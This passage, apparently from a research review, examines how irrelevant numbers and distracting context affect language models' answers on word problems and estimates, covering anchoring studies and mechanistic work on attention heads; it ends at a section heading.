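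Gema and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. The models often focused on the distractors, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and gave a wrong answer. They tried to use all the information in the prompt. Zhou, Ling and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also associate extended reasoning with abandoning correct answers.

A simple version of dilution does not easily explain this pattern. The prompt contains the same numbers however long the model thinks, yet the model ignores the irrelevant ones when it thinks briefly and sometimes uses them when it thinks at length. Dilution might still explain this, because the model's reasoning becomes part of the context, so a model that keeps discussing a probability adds tokens that compete with the apple and the orange. The third view explains the pattern more directly, since a model that thinks at length may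 find a reason why somebody mentioned the probability.

Numbers were not essential to the effect. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to reason at length, its accuracy fell to about 80% with code snippets as distractors, a larger drop than with the numerical statements. R1 was more stable with code than with numbers. Code can contain digits, so this test doesn't exclude numbers entirely, but the snippets mislead by suggesting a different way to count rather than by supplying a figure to add.

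In another version, the distractors made the question resemble a famous paradox, and o3 did better with more of them when the researchers controlled its reasoning. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra material hid the resemblance, so o3 answered the easy question instead of treating it as a hard puzzle.

These results apply to trivial questions. On GSM-IC, the reasoning models that Gema and colleagues tested stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. Multi-step problems also require some reasoning before the answer, and the models in Qu and Gomes's study solved few problems, even in their original form, when they had to answer immediately.

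### Instructions, examples and training

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information helps a little. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, this instruction raised Codex's accuracy on GSM-IC when reasoning step by step from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to irrelevant information. An instruction that only told the model to solve school mathematics problems made no significant difference. Since the irrelevant numbers were still in the prompt, the improvement suggests that a model's assumptions about relevance contribute to the errors.

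The same advice added 1 to 3 points on questions about football reports, which are full of numbers that any given question doesn't need. Relevance is harder to define in natural text like this. For instance, the paper's sample solution counts a 9-yard fumble return as the shortest touchdown run, although the report also describes an 11-yard run.

Accuracy was higher when the researchers had Codex solve each GSM-IC problem 20 times and took the most common answer. It rose to 88.1% with step-by-step reasoning and to 93.4% when the model first split the problem into subproblems. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of problems. This counts against the strongest form of failed selection, in which a model cannot tell relevant numbers from irrelevant ones. Codex usually could, but not reliably on any single attempt. Even with voting, it solved at most 45 of the 100 original problems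 every time, whichever of the tested irrelevant sentences was added.

Training on problems with distractors also improves results. Anantheswaran and colleagues trained Qwen-2 and Mistral models on such problems from ProbleMathic and raised their accuracy on altered problems by about 8%, well short of the 26% that models lost on average. In the GSM-DC study, training with many distractors produced the most robust models, including on types of problem not covered in training. A search procedure that scored partial solutions and kept the most promising ones improved results by up to 6.29%. But models trained only on short problems did much worse on longer ones, so they had not learned a general rule for ignoring irrelevant quantities.

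Worked examples in the prompt can raise or lower accuracy. One example containing an irrelevant sentence, with a solution that ignored it, raised Codex's step-by-step accuracy on GSM-IC to 76.8% and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary problems. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the examples but not the question, and kept the solutions correct. In one altered example, the problem gives the marbles' weight in kilograms, which is irrelevant because the solution only counts them. Such changes could substantially lower accuracy on word problems, logic puzzles and sentiment judgements, particularly in smaller models and when more of the examples were altered.

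Their models include Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4, which are newer than those in most of the studies above. Qiu and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch in which the examples prime the model for a different kind of question. A number in an example can therefore lower accuracy even when the example's solution explicitly leaves it out. However, lower accuracy again does not show whether that number, or any other from the examples, appeared in the wrong answers.

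## Whether irrelevant numbers shift estimates

Estimates can reveal smaller effects of an irrelevant number than word problems can, because an answer to a word problem is either right or wrong, while an estimate can shift by any amount. Psychologists call a number that pulls an estimate towards itself an anchor, and they call the effect anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in people in 1974.

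Estimates also help to distinguish the three views. When a model estimates the length of a river, it relies on information from its training, so the prompt contains no relevant number for an unrelated one to draw attention away from. Dilution might make the estimate worse, but it would not explain a shift towards the anchor. Simple blending predicts a shift wherever the number comes from. The third view predicts one only if the prompt gives the model reason to think the number is informative.

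### The anchoring index

Suppose a model has to estimate how long a train journey takes. It answers 120 minutes when the prompt mentions an anchor of 190 minutes, and 60 minutes when the anchor is 40. Dividing the change in the answer by the change in the anchor gives the anchoring index mentioned earlier:

$$\frac{120 - 60}{190 - 40} = \frac{60}{150} = 0.4$$

An index of 0 means the model gives the same answer with both anchors. An index of 1 means the answers are as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if the model repeated each anchor. The index is negative if the higher anchor produces the lower answer, and above 1 if the answers are further apart than the anchors.

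Under the earlier formula for estimates, these two answers imply that the model would answer about 73 minutes with no anchor. If its actual answer is 60, the low anchor had no effect and the high anchor caused the whole difference between the two answers. The index would also be 0 if both anchors raised the answer from 60 to 80, even though both had affected it. A good experiment therefore includes a prompt with no anchor.

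### Comparison questions and slot machines

Some anchoring experiments use anchors that are relevant to the question. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun compared models' answers after high and low hints. Only 11 of 162 differences went against the direction of the hints, whereas about 81 would have done so if the hints had no effect. However, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) describes the hints as facts and expert opinions, which a sensible reader would also use.

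Huang and colleagues tested eleven models with two kinds of anchor. In 60 comparison questions, the model first had to say whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, such as 2,500, and then estimate the quantity. The other 40 questions each followed a plainly unrelated statement. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about a pelican's weight. DeepSeek-R1 generated the questions from examples, and people then selected those that were unfamiliar to models and checked the answers.

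The researchers usually asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. The slot-machine test had no pair of high and low anchors, so they compared answers with and without the extra sentence, and counted a question as anchored if the answers differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

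| Model | Mean index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

In eight of the eleven models, the comparison anchored estimates on more questions than the unrelated number did. This favours the third view, because asking whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords suggests that 2,500 is a plausible figure. But the comparison also leaves the model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" in the context, and a model that has said "higher" has to give an estimate above 2,500 to be consistent.

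Some of the questions also have no correct answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) reviewed the 60 comparison questions and rejected 24, of which 19 were about things such as preferences, bargaining or pay rather than facts. If somebody asks what a fair price would be and mentions a figure, that figure is a reasonable guide to the answer.

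Huang and colleagues made negative indices positive before averaging them, so random variation raises the mean. If the true index were 0 for every question but chance produced values of 0.1 and −0.1, the reported mean would be 0.1 rather than 0.

The 20% threshold in the slot-machine test has a similar problem. Suppose a model, when asked how much a pelican weighs, answers 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, whatever else the prompt mentions. Randomly paired answers would differ by about 21% on average, even without anchoring. The significance test should exclude most such cases, but a significant change could still be a move away from the anchor. The shares in the last column therefore show how often an unrelated number changed the answers, and some of those changes may not have been toward that number.

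Even so, the slot-machine result for small models is hard to explain by chance. An unrelated number changed Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers on most questions, but it changed the answers of the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B on only two of 40.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, though none of the strategies they tried eliminated it. The comparison between models only weakly supports that conclusion. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was anchored on 25% of all questions, and GPT-4o, which does not, was anchored on 27%. GPT-4o did slightly better than R1 in the slot-machine test. The researchers also used activation patching to trace anchoring to early layers, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) has since looked for the components and connections involved.

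### Confident models resist, even when they are wrong

Owusu and Feldman (2026) also used the slot machine in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. They put a statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 64" before asking how old Gandhi was when he died. The high anchor for this question was 79, and the correct answer is 78. They asked six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 50 factual questions from a collection of anchoring experiments on people. From each of the Llama and Qwen families, they tested a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

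The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to nine candidate answers, rather than asking it to write one. They used the highest of these probabilities when the prompt had no anchor as the model's confidence. They then measured how much probability an anchor moved from some candidates to others. If an anchor lowers the probability of 78 by 0.1 and raises that of 64 by the same amount, the shift is 0.1.

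Anchors shifted confident models less, by about 0.04 for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Once the researchers had accounted for confidence, the accuracy of the model's original estimate made no detectable difference, so anchors shifted confident wrong answers about as much as confident right ones. The main results held when the researchers expanded the set to 99 questions.

One explanation for why anchors shift confident models less is that models treat the anchor as evidence and give it less weight when they are already confident. The difference could also come from the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers and an anchor raises the score of one by 1. If that answer's probability was 0.5, it rises to 0.73. If it was 0.1, it rises to 0.23, and if it was 0.01, it rises only to about 0.03. The same increase in score therefore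 changes a confident model's probabilities much less, even if the model doesn't discount the anchor. Comparing shifts in scores instead of probabilities would help distinguish the two explanations.

The relationship was stronger after instruction training and in the models trained on R1's outputs. It was clear in the Llama base model and marginal in the Qwen one, but too weak to detect when the two were pooled. Owusu and Feldman suggest that pooling hides the link because the two base models express confidence on different scales.

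The direction of the shifts does more to distinguish the three views. In the base models, at least 92% of the shifts went towards the anchor, whether it was high or low. The third view doesn't explain this well, since a slot machine has nothing to do with Gandhi's age. Blending explains it better, as does a tendency to repeat any number that has just appeared.

In the Gandhi example, both anchors are among the nine candidates, so copying could produce the whole effect. If the anchor of 64 makes only the answer 64 more probable, the model is copying, but if it also makes 67 and 70 more probable, blending is the better explanation. The published measures, the total shift in probability and the change in the average answer, can't distinguish these two patterns.

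High anchors had more effect than low ones, and in the instruction-trained models low anchors had little anchoring effect. Between 78% and 86% of the shifts after a high anchor went upwards, but only 50% to 64% of those after a low anchor went downwards, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The low anchors still changed the probabilities, but not in a consistent direction.

### Known facts and invented quantities

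If confidence protects a model from anchoring, a number should have least effect on facts the model knows well and most effect on quantities it knows nothing about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found this contrast in gpt-oss-120B between questions about general knowledge and questions about invented commodities, whose quantities no model could have learned. Half the prompts told the model it was taking part in a study of anchoring, and the rest presented the questions as a routine task. The prompts also varied the personality the model was told to adopt.

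For general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000 in all six conditions. For invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model returned the anchor almost unchanged. Bose points out that this may be rational, because the anchor is the only information the prompt gives about an invented quantity.

The rule described earlier, which averages information weighted by its reliability, gives the same extremes. The anchor gets almost no weight when the model remembers the answer exactly and nearly all the weight when it remembers nothing. A fixed amount of blending would instead pull estimates somewhat toward the anchor on both kinds of question. The informative cases are questions whose answers the model half-remembers, which Bose did not test.

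A median of zero also does not rule out an anchoring effect. The index would have a median of zero if the anchor had no effect on 60% of the answers and pulled the other 40% strongly upward. Each condition had 150 to 160 usable answers, but each question was asked 20 times, so there were probably only about eight separate questions. The results also come from a single model.

Telling the model that the study was about anchoring did not weaken the effect on invented quantities. When the model had no assigned personality, the index rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01. This may not count against the third view, even though somebody who knows that an experiment is about anchoring has good reason to distrust the number. The model had nothing else to base an answer on, and it may have produced the result that it associates with such experiments. In another test by Bose, the same model never followed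 a group's unanimous wrong answer until the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, and then it did so 83% of the time.

### The same number from a random source or a reliable one

The test proposed earlier for the third view keeps the number the same and changes only how the prompt describes it. Borjigin and colleagues' AnchorBench (2026) compares plausible with irrelevant anchors, and Jhang goes further by attributing the same number to different sources. One version of the prompt attributes it to an unrelated random-number generator and asks the model whether the true value is higher or lower. The other attributes it to a "reliable reference source".

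The experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 from the set by Huang and colleagues and 20 new ones. For each question, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. For a river 300 km long, the anchors would be 450 km and 200 km.

Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so that an error of 10% counts equally for a river and a person's age. If a model answers 330 km after the high anchor and 280 km after the low one, its index is

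$$\frac{\ln 330 - \ln 280}{\ln 450 - \ln 200} \approx \frac{0.16}{0.81} \approx 0.2$$

The table gives the mean index for each model. The last column is the sum of the two before it, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Random number | Extra pull from a reliable source | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) | 0.49 |
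| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) | −0.37 |

Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved when the number was random, but moved almost half the distance between the anchors when the same number came from a reliable source. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a weaker version of this pattern when it did little reasoning. Unlike simple blending, the third view predicts this difference.

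Knowledge alone doesn't explain why the random number had almost no effect on the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. In a preliminary check on 20 estimates without an anchor, GPT-6.1 Sol already knew 80% of the answers and Sonnet 5.5 knew 70%. That knowledge might have led them to ignore any anchor, but the reliable source shifted their answers to the same 50 questions.

Both kinds of number had little effect on the estimates of Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning, so its results don't show that it distinguishes between good and bad sources. The pull of the random number was 0.03, which is tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero (0.01 to 0.07). The model may have had enough confidence in its own answer to override the supposedly reliable source, which would be sensible because that source's numbers were all wrong.

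The figures for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too uncertain to interpret. The interval for the random number ran from −0.94 to 0.98 in gpt-oss-120b and from −0.23 to 2.23 in Qwen3-8B. A few extreme answers could make the intervals this wide. If a model confuses metres and kilometres in one answer, that question's index changes by about 8.5, which shifts the mean over 50 questions by 0.17. A median would be much less sensitive to such mistakes.

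Jhang published the study plan before collecting the main data, but did not formally test the difference between the two sources for any model. Preliminary checks had ruled out that test, in some cases because the model could already answer too many of the questions correctly and in others because the test would have had too little statistical power. The difference is large in the first two models, with intervals well away from zero, but it is an exploratory result from a single study and needs repeating.

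The experiment also lacks a version in which the number has no stated source. Calling the source reliable or random comes close to telling the model whether to use the number. The claim that a model uses a number because it is in the prompt is about numbers without such labels, such as an order number in an email. An index near 0.4 for an unlabelled number would mean that the model treats numbers as relevant by default, while an index near zero would mean that it uses them only when given a reason to.

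A mean index of 0.49 can also result from quite different behaviours. Sonnet 5.5 might have moved halfway towards the source's figure on every question, as it would if it weighed that figure against its memory. Or it might have adopted the source's figure on half the questions and ignored it on the rest, as it would if it chose between the source and its memory each time.

In a parallel experiment without anchors in the same study, Jhang asked models how likely one of two everyday options was to be better for somebody. Most models' answers changed little when the prompt said that a computer setting or similar default had been chosen at random, but changed considerably when it said that an independent adviser had recommended the option. Here too, the effect depended on whether the extra information was relevant to the question.

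Jhang also had each model give five estimates with weights, to see whether considering several possibilities would reduce anchoring. The index for the random number fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Both changes are well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives no good reason to use this format to reduce anchoring.

### How far the result depends on the design

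These studies differ in their questions, anchors and measures, and each choice can change the conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed this by running an anchoring experiment in 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for handling extreme answers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick versions that show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, and could even find several models that show the same result.

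Vaccaro presents this as an illustration of why researchers should commit to a design in advance, and makes no claim about whether anchoring in models is real. The range alone would be a poor basis for such a claim. If every version had a true index of 0.3 and random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest and highest of 2,430 independent results would typically be about −0.7 and 1.3. Some of the variation probably also reflects real differences in the effect, because models know the answers to some questions and not others.

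One of the choices, which bears directly on relevance, was whether the anchor appeared in a comparison, as part of the question's text, or incidentally. If models use numbers that seem relevant, the index should be highest for the comparison and lowest for the incidental mention. Vaccaro reports only the overall spread but has made the data public, so other researchers could check this across all nine models.

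According to Bose, Pagliaro tested eleven biases in eight models and found that, for most of them, prompt wording contributed more uncertainty than chance variation between answers. An index from a single prompt template may therefore have a narrow margin of error and still change a good deal when somebody rephrases the question.

A further difficulty is that in practical settings the anchor is often partly relevant. Jhang cites work by Takenami and colleagues on simulated price negotiations, in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. An opening offer is an anchor, but it also reveals something about what the other side wants. Ignoring it completely would be a mistake, so the ideal index in such a case is not zero.

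### One irrelevant number at a time

The experiments above put one irrelevant number in each prompt, so they can show that a model sometimes uses such a number, but not that it uses every number it reads. If a prompt contained ten irrelevant numbers, the answer might shift towards their average, the last one, or the one that looks most like a possible answer.

A small pilot by Jhang added one irrelevant number, an anchor, to problems that already contained relevant numbers. GPT-4o-mini was asked to combine figures for two groups into an overall percentage and give several weighted estimates. Its answers were 3.3 percentage points higher after a high anchor than after a low one. When it answered on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the difference was equivalent to 0.9 percentage points. Each condition had only four problems, so neither figure is reliable.

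A larger experiment in the same study shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model has copied a number. Four models had to calculate a probability from three figures, all relevant. When the problem gave percentages and the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, 31% of responses repeated one of those figures. On a scale from 0 to 13, this fell to 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 percentage points. When Jhang converted the answers back to percentages, the share that matched a figure in the prompt had not clearly changed. A model can therefore copy a number by converting it to a new scale, and a search for repeated digits would miss it.

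To test whether a model uses every irrelevant number, an experimenter could vary each one independently. A prompt might contain a room number, an order number and a bus number, each either 100 or 900, which gives eight combinations. To find a number's weight, the experimenter subtracts the model's average answer when that number is 100 from its average answer when it is 900, then divides the difference by 800. If a model estimates a river's length and gives each number a weight of 0.1, raising any one of them from 100 to 900 should raise the estimate by 80 km, and raising all three should raise it by 240 km. If the model uses only the last number, changing the other two should have no effect.

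The experimenter could then add more irrelevant numbers. If the numbers compete for attention, each should get less weight as more are added, so any single number might anchor the estimate less in a crowded prompt than in a short one. The third view also predicts this, because a number looks less deliberate among many others. Adding the same amount of text without numbers instead would help to separate the two explanations, because that text also competes for attention but does little to make the original number look less deliberate.

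## How irrelevant content reaches the answer inside the model

If irrelevant text does harm by taking attention weight from everything else, the harm should be spread over many attention heads, and returning the weight should repair it. If particular components carry the irrelevant content to the answer, disabling those few should be enough to prevent the harm. Attention maps can't show which explanation is right, because a model can give text a lot of attention weight without that text having much effect on the answer. Interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and see how the answer changes, provide better evidence.

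### An early study of useless numbers

*Understanding LLM Attention on Useless Numbers in Word Problems*, a student project from 2023, tried both approaches on Llama 2 7B-chat. The students generated subtraction problems, each with two necessary numbers and one useless one. In one, Jack has 7 sponges, Jill takes 4, and Jack then gets 2 badges. The model had to answer concisely, and it solved 55 of 100 problems.

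When the students averaged attention over all the heads, they found no significant difference between useless and necessary numbers, or between problems the model solved and problems it got wrong. *Lost in the Noise* later did find a difference between solved and failed problems in a newer model that writes out its reasoning. The average may look even if one head attends only to the necessary numbers and another only to the useless one, and the students did notice individual heads that focused on particular numbers.

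They then multiplied the attention scores for the useless number by a factor between 0 and 5, in every layer, before the softmax. Accuracy was highest when they halved the scores. With factors slightly above 1, the model often answered with the useless number. In one problem, Jack started with 7 coasters, lost 2 and received 3 badges, and the model said he had 3 coasters. Larger factors produced nonsense. These results suggest that attention to a number can cause a model to copy it.

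The benefit of halving the scores is much less certain. Each factor had only 30 samples, so at an accuracy of 55% the margin of error is about 18 points. Halving also lowers a token's weight only if its score is positive (4 becomes 2), and raises it if the score is negative (−4 becomes −2). The students may therefore have reduced attention to the useless number in some heads and increased it in others.

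### A sentence about computers

*The Intrusion Pathway* used more precise interventions, though mostly on questions without numbers. The experiments covered five open-weight base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL. Each model completed sentences with or without other text before them. Some sentences tested factual knowledge, and others tested whether the model could keep track of people, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

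The table shows how different prefixes changed the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is".

| Prefix | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

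The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as a false statement about the capital did. But a lower logit does not necessarily make an answer less likely, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logits of "Berlin", "Munich" and every other token fell by 1.1, the probabilities would stay the same.

When the prefix was short, much of the fall was of this harmless kind. In Llama, short irrelevant prefixes lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the best competitor shrank by only 0.28. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered the logit by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen, short prefixes raised both the logit and the lead.

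The researchers also varied the prefix length from 1 to 300 tokens. The fall in the logit levelled off at around 50 tokens. Under simple dilution, the logit should have kept falling, because each added token takes attention weight from the question.

### Blocking attention and restoring outputs

Some heads attend selectively rather than spreading their attention over the whole context. The researchers identified ten heads in the middle layers of each model that attend to the answer when the prefix contains it. These heads gave such an answer between 19% and 27% of their attention, but gave unrelated filler only about 1%.

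The researchers intervened on all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers in two ways, with very different results. When they stopped the last position, where the model predicts its answer, from attending to the prefix, the correct answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. When they instead replaced the heads' outputs at that position with their outputs from a run without the prefix, they restored between 41% and 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. The paper gives that range for all five, but its appendix shows no reliable recovery in Qwen with long prefixes, and with short ones Qwen had no loss to recover.

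When a mask blocks attention to some tokens, the softmax gives their weight to the remaining ones. Blocking the prefix should therefore have reversed any dilution at the last position in these layers. It barely helped, so most of the damage must have reached the heads another way. The heads may have attended to question words whose vectors the prefix had already changed, or earlier layers may have changed the vector at the last position.

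Restoring the outputs isn't a practical remedy because it requires a second run without the irrelevant text. It also removed between a third and seven eighths of the benefit of a helpful prefix.

### Distraction through the question's own tokens

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, tested an indirect route of this kind in vision-language models, which process images as tokens alongside text. They added up to five irrelevant images to each of 9,052 multiple-choice questions about a single image. Across three models, five irrelevant images reduced average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Five black images of the same size reduced it by 3.2 points, so the extra tokens alone account for about a quarter of the drop.

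Finding the right image was only part of the models' difficulty. Qwen2.5-VL could identify it at least 81% of the time on every benchmark, even with five distractors. When the prompt named the right image, the model regained only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy it had lost. Its accuracy recovered fully only when the researchers removed the other images. In the terms used earlier, the model could select the relevant image and still integrate the others.

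To find how the distractors reached the answer, Huynh and colleagues blocked different connections in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL. They counted how many answers this corrected among questions the model had got wrong because of the distractors, and how many it made wrong among questions the model had got right despite them.

| Blocked connection | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
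| Distractor images to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| Distractor images to text | 47% | 5% |
| Earlier content to each image | 10% | 57% |
| Distractor images to the answer position | 3% | 2% |

Most of the repairable damage therefore passed through the text, including the question's tokens. An attention map of the answer position would not have shown this, because five distractors raised that position's total attention to images only from 3.6% to 5.1%. The question's tokens gave 10% to 15% of their attention to images, and the relevant image's share of this fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five.

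That fall is a form of dilution, but it happens at the question's tokens instead of where the model produces its answer. Blocking the distractors both restores the relevant image's weight and removes the distractors' content, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two causes the harm. The results with black images suggest that content matters more.

Huynh and colleagues reduced the problem by training Qwen2.5-VL on questions with distractors. On a strict measure, its accuracy with five distractors rose from 51.4% to 64.1%, and it reached 67.0% when they also rewarded the model for giving the same answers with and without the distractors. In both cases, the question's tokens attended less to irrelevant images, although the training did not target attention directly.

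A similar route could exist for numbers in text. In the GSM-IC problem about Maria's soap, the sentence about her neighbour comes just before the question, so the question's tokens can absorb information from it. They couldn't if the sentence came after the question, because tokens can't attend to later ones. *The Intrusion Pathway* reports that the correct logit fell by about the same amount whether the irrelevant text came before or after the sentence that the model had to complete, so the question's tokens can't be the only route for text.

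### Intrusion heads

The researchers behind *The Intrusion Pathway* also searched for individual heads associated with the damage. They scored each head $h$ over $N$ questions:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \max\big(0,\ c_i^{\text{without}} - c_i^{\text{with}}\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention weight from the last position to the irrelevant prefix, and the two $c_i$ terms are the head's direct contributions to the correct answer's logit without and with the prefix. Suppose a head gives the prefix a weight of 0.2 and its contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.3. That question adds 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04 to the sum. If the head attends to the prefix but its contribution does not fall, the question adds nothing.

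The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the layers. These heads lose support for the correct answer, which is expected because the score selects them for it. Identifying which tokens the lost support used to come from is more informative.

The table shows this for a fixed set of twenty intrusion heads in each model, excluding heads that are important for retrieving useful information. The first two columns of figures show changes in attention weight after a short irrelevant prefix. The other three show changes in the heads' combined support for the correct answer, split by the tokens it comes from. "Subject and relation" refers to words such as "Germany" and "capital".

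| Model | Weight on prefix | Weight on opening marker | Support from prefix | Support from subject and relation | Support from last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.23 | −0.09 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.14 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −2.49 | −0.37 |

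As dilution predicts, the correct answer loses support in every model mainly because the query tokens contribute less. The sentence about computers does not directly reduce support for "Berlin".

The details fit dilution only in some models. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, "Germany" and "capital" contribute much less when the prefix takes some of the attention. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the weight that goes to the prefix comes from the marker that opens the sequence. As explained earlier, many heads put surplus attention on that marker, so the question loses almost nothing when the prefix takes it. The subject and relation words contribute slightly more than they do without the prefix, and the support for the answer disappears at the last token instead. The vector at that position already contains the results of earlier layers, so the drop may reflect changes made before these heads act.

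The prefix reduced support for the correct answer much less when measured against neutral filler of the same length. This suggests that filler does much of the same harm, so part of the effect probably comes from extra text in general. Even compared with filler, the prefix raised the intrusion heads' support for its own words, such as "Computers", so these heads also copy content. If a prefix contained a number, the same copying might make that number a more likely answer, but the researchers didn't test this.

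### Giving the lost weight back

If dilution causes the harm, giving the question back its lost weight should help even when the head goes on reading the prefix. *The Intrusion Pathway* includes this test. Let $P$ be the part of a head's output that comes from the prefix, $U$ the part that comes from everything else, and $a$ the weight on the prefix. Masking the prefix changes the output from $P + U$ to

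$$\frac{U}{1-a}$$

The mask therefore removes $P$ and also strengthens $U$. When the prefix has a weight of 0.2, the mask multiplies $U$ by 1.25. The researchers separated the two effects by applying each one alone to the twenty heads.

Strengthening $U$ while keeping $P$ reverses only the dilution. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the probability of the correct answer by about 15% after a long prefix, equivalent to a rise from 0.40 to 0.46. The increase was below 4% in the other four models, with no detectable effect in Llama. Dilution in these heads therefore contributes to the harm in at least some models but explains little of it in the newer ones. Dilution could still matter in other heads or at other positions.

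To measure how much of the damage involves intrusion heads, the researchers gave the twenty highest-scoring heads their outputs from a run without the prefix. Llama and Mistral regained between 18% and 24% of the lost logit, compared with less than 4% for twenty random heads. Llama has 1,024 heads, so about 2% of them accounted for nearly a quarter of its loss, while most of the loss came from elsewhere in the model.

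### Masking ten heads on real tasks

For a practical test, the researchers chose about ten intrusion heads per model, again leaving out those that retrieve useful information. They masked these heads' attention to the context on the GSM-IC and GSM-DC word problems described earlier, on HotpotQA, and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions about research abstracts. The mask recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors.

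On GSM-IC, Mistral solved 66% of the original problems, 38% with the irrelevant sentence added, and 51% with the sentence added and the heads masked. Llama solved 64%, 47% and 59%. These results matter most for irrelevant numbers because masking helped with arithmetic even though the researchers had chosen the heads using factual questions. They don't show whether the irrelevant numbers disappeared from the wrong answers.

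The 57% average recovery over the four tasks is somewhat generous. The paper's main table gives 63% for PubMedQA, but its appendix gives 45% over nine combinations of model and number of distractors. Using 45% lowers the average to about 52%.

It is also unclear why the mask works. On the factual questions, masking ten heads raised the correct answer's logit in Llama by only 0.009 after a short prefix and 0.015 after a long one, about 1% of the drop. The heads may matter more when the distractor resembles the question, as it does in the word problems. Or tiny improvements at each generated token may add up over a long solution.

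A broader mask covering the twenty highest-scoring heads recovered only 31% of the lost accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the mask also blocking heads that retrieve useful information. Some heads may also attend to irrelevant text and reduce its effect, like the 134 heads that Qu and Gomes found worked against using an irrelevant clause.

The mask blocks whichever part of the prompt someone specifies, whether or not that part is relevant. When a prompt contained both a helpful and an irrelevant sentence and the mask covered both, the correct answer became less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Anyone who already knows which sentence is irrelevant can delete it, so the mask is more useful as evidence about the model than as a remedy.

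The study compares the mask with a much larger intervention that recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. At each generated token, the researchers replaced the whole vector at the last position with the vector from a run without the distractor. They did this two layers before the end of the model, when that run had almost finished computing its answer, so nearly full recovery is expected and is little evidence of where the damage starts.

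### Measuring the contribution of an anchor

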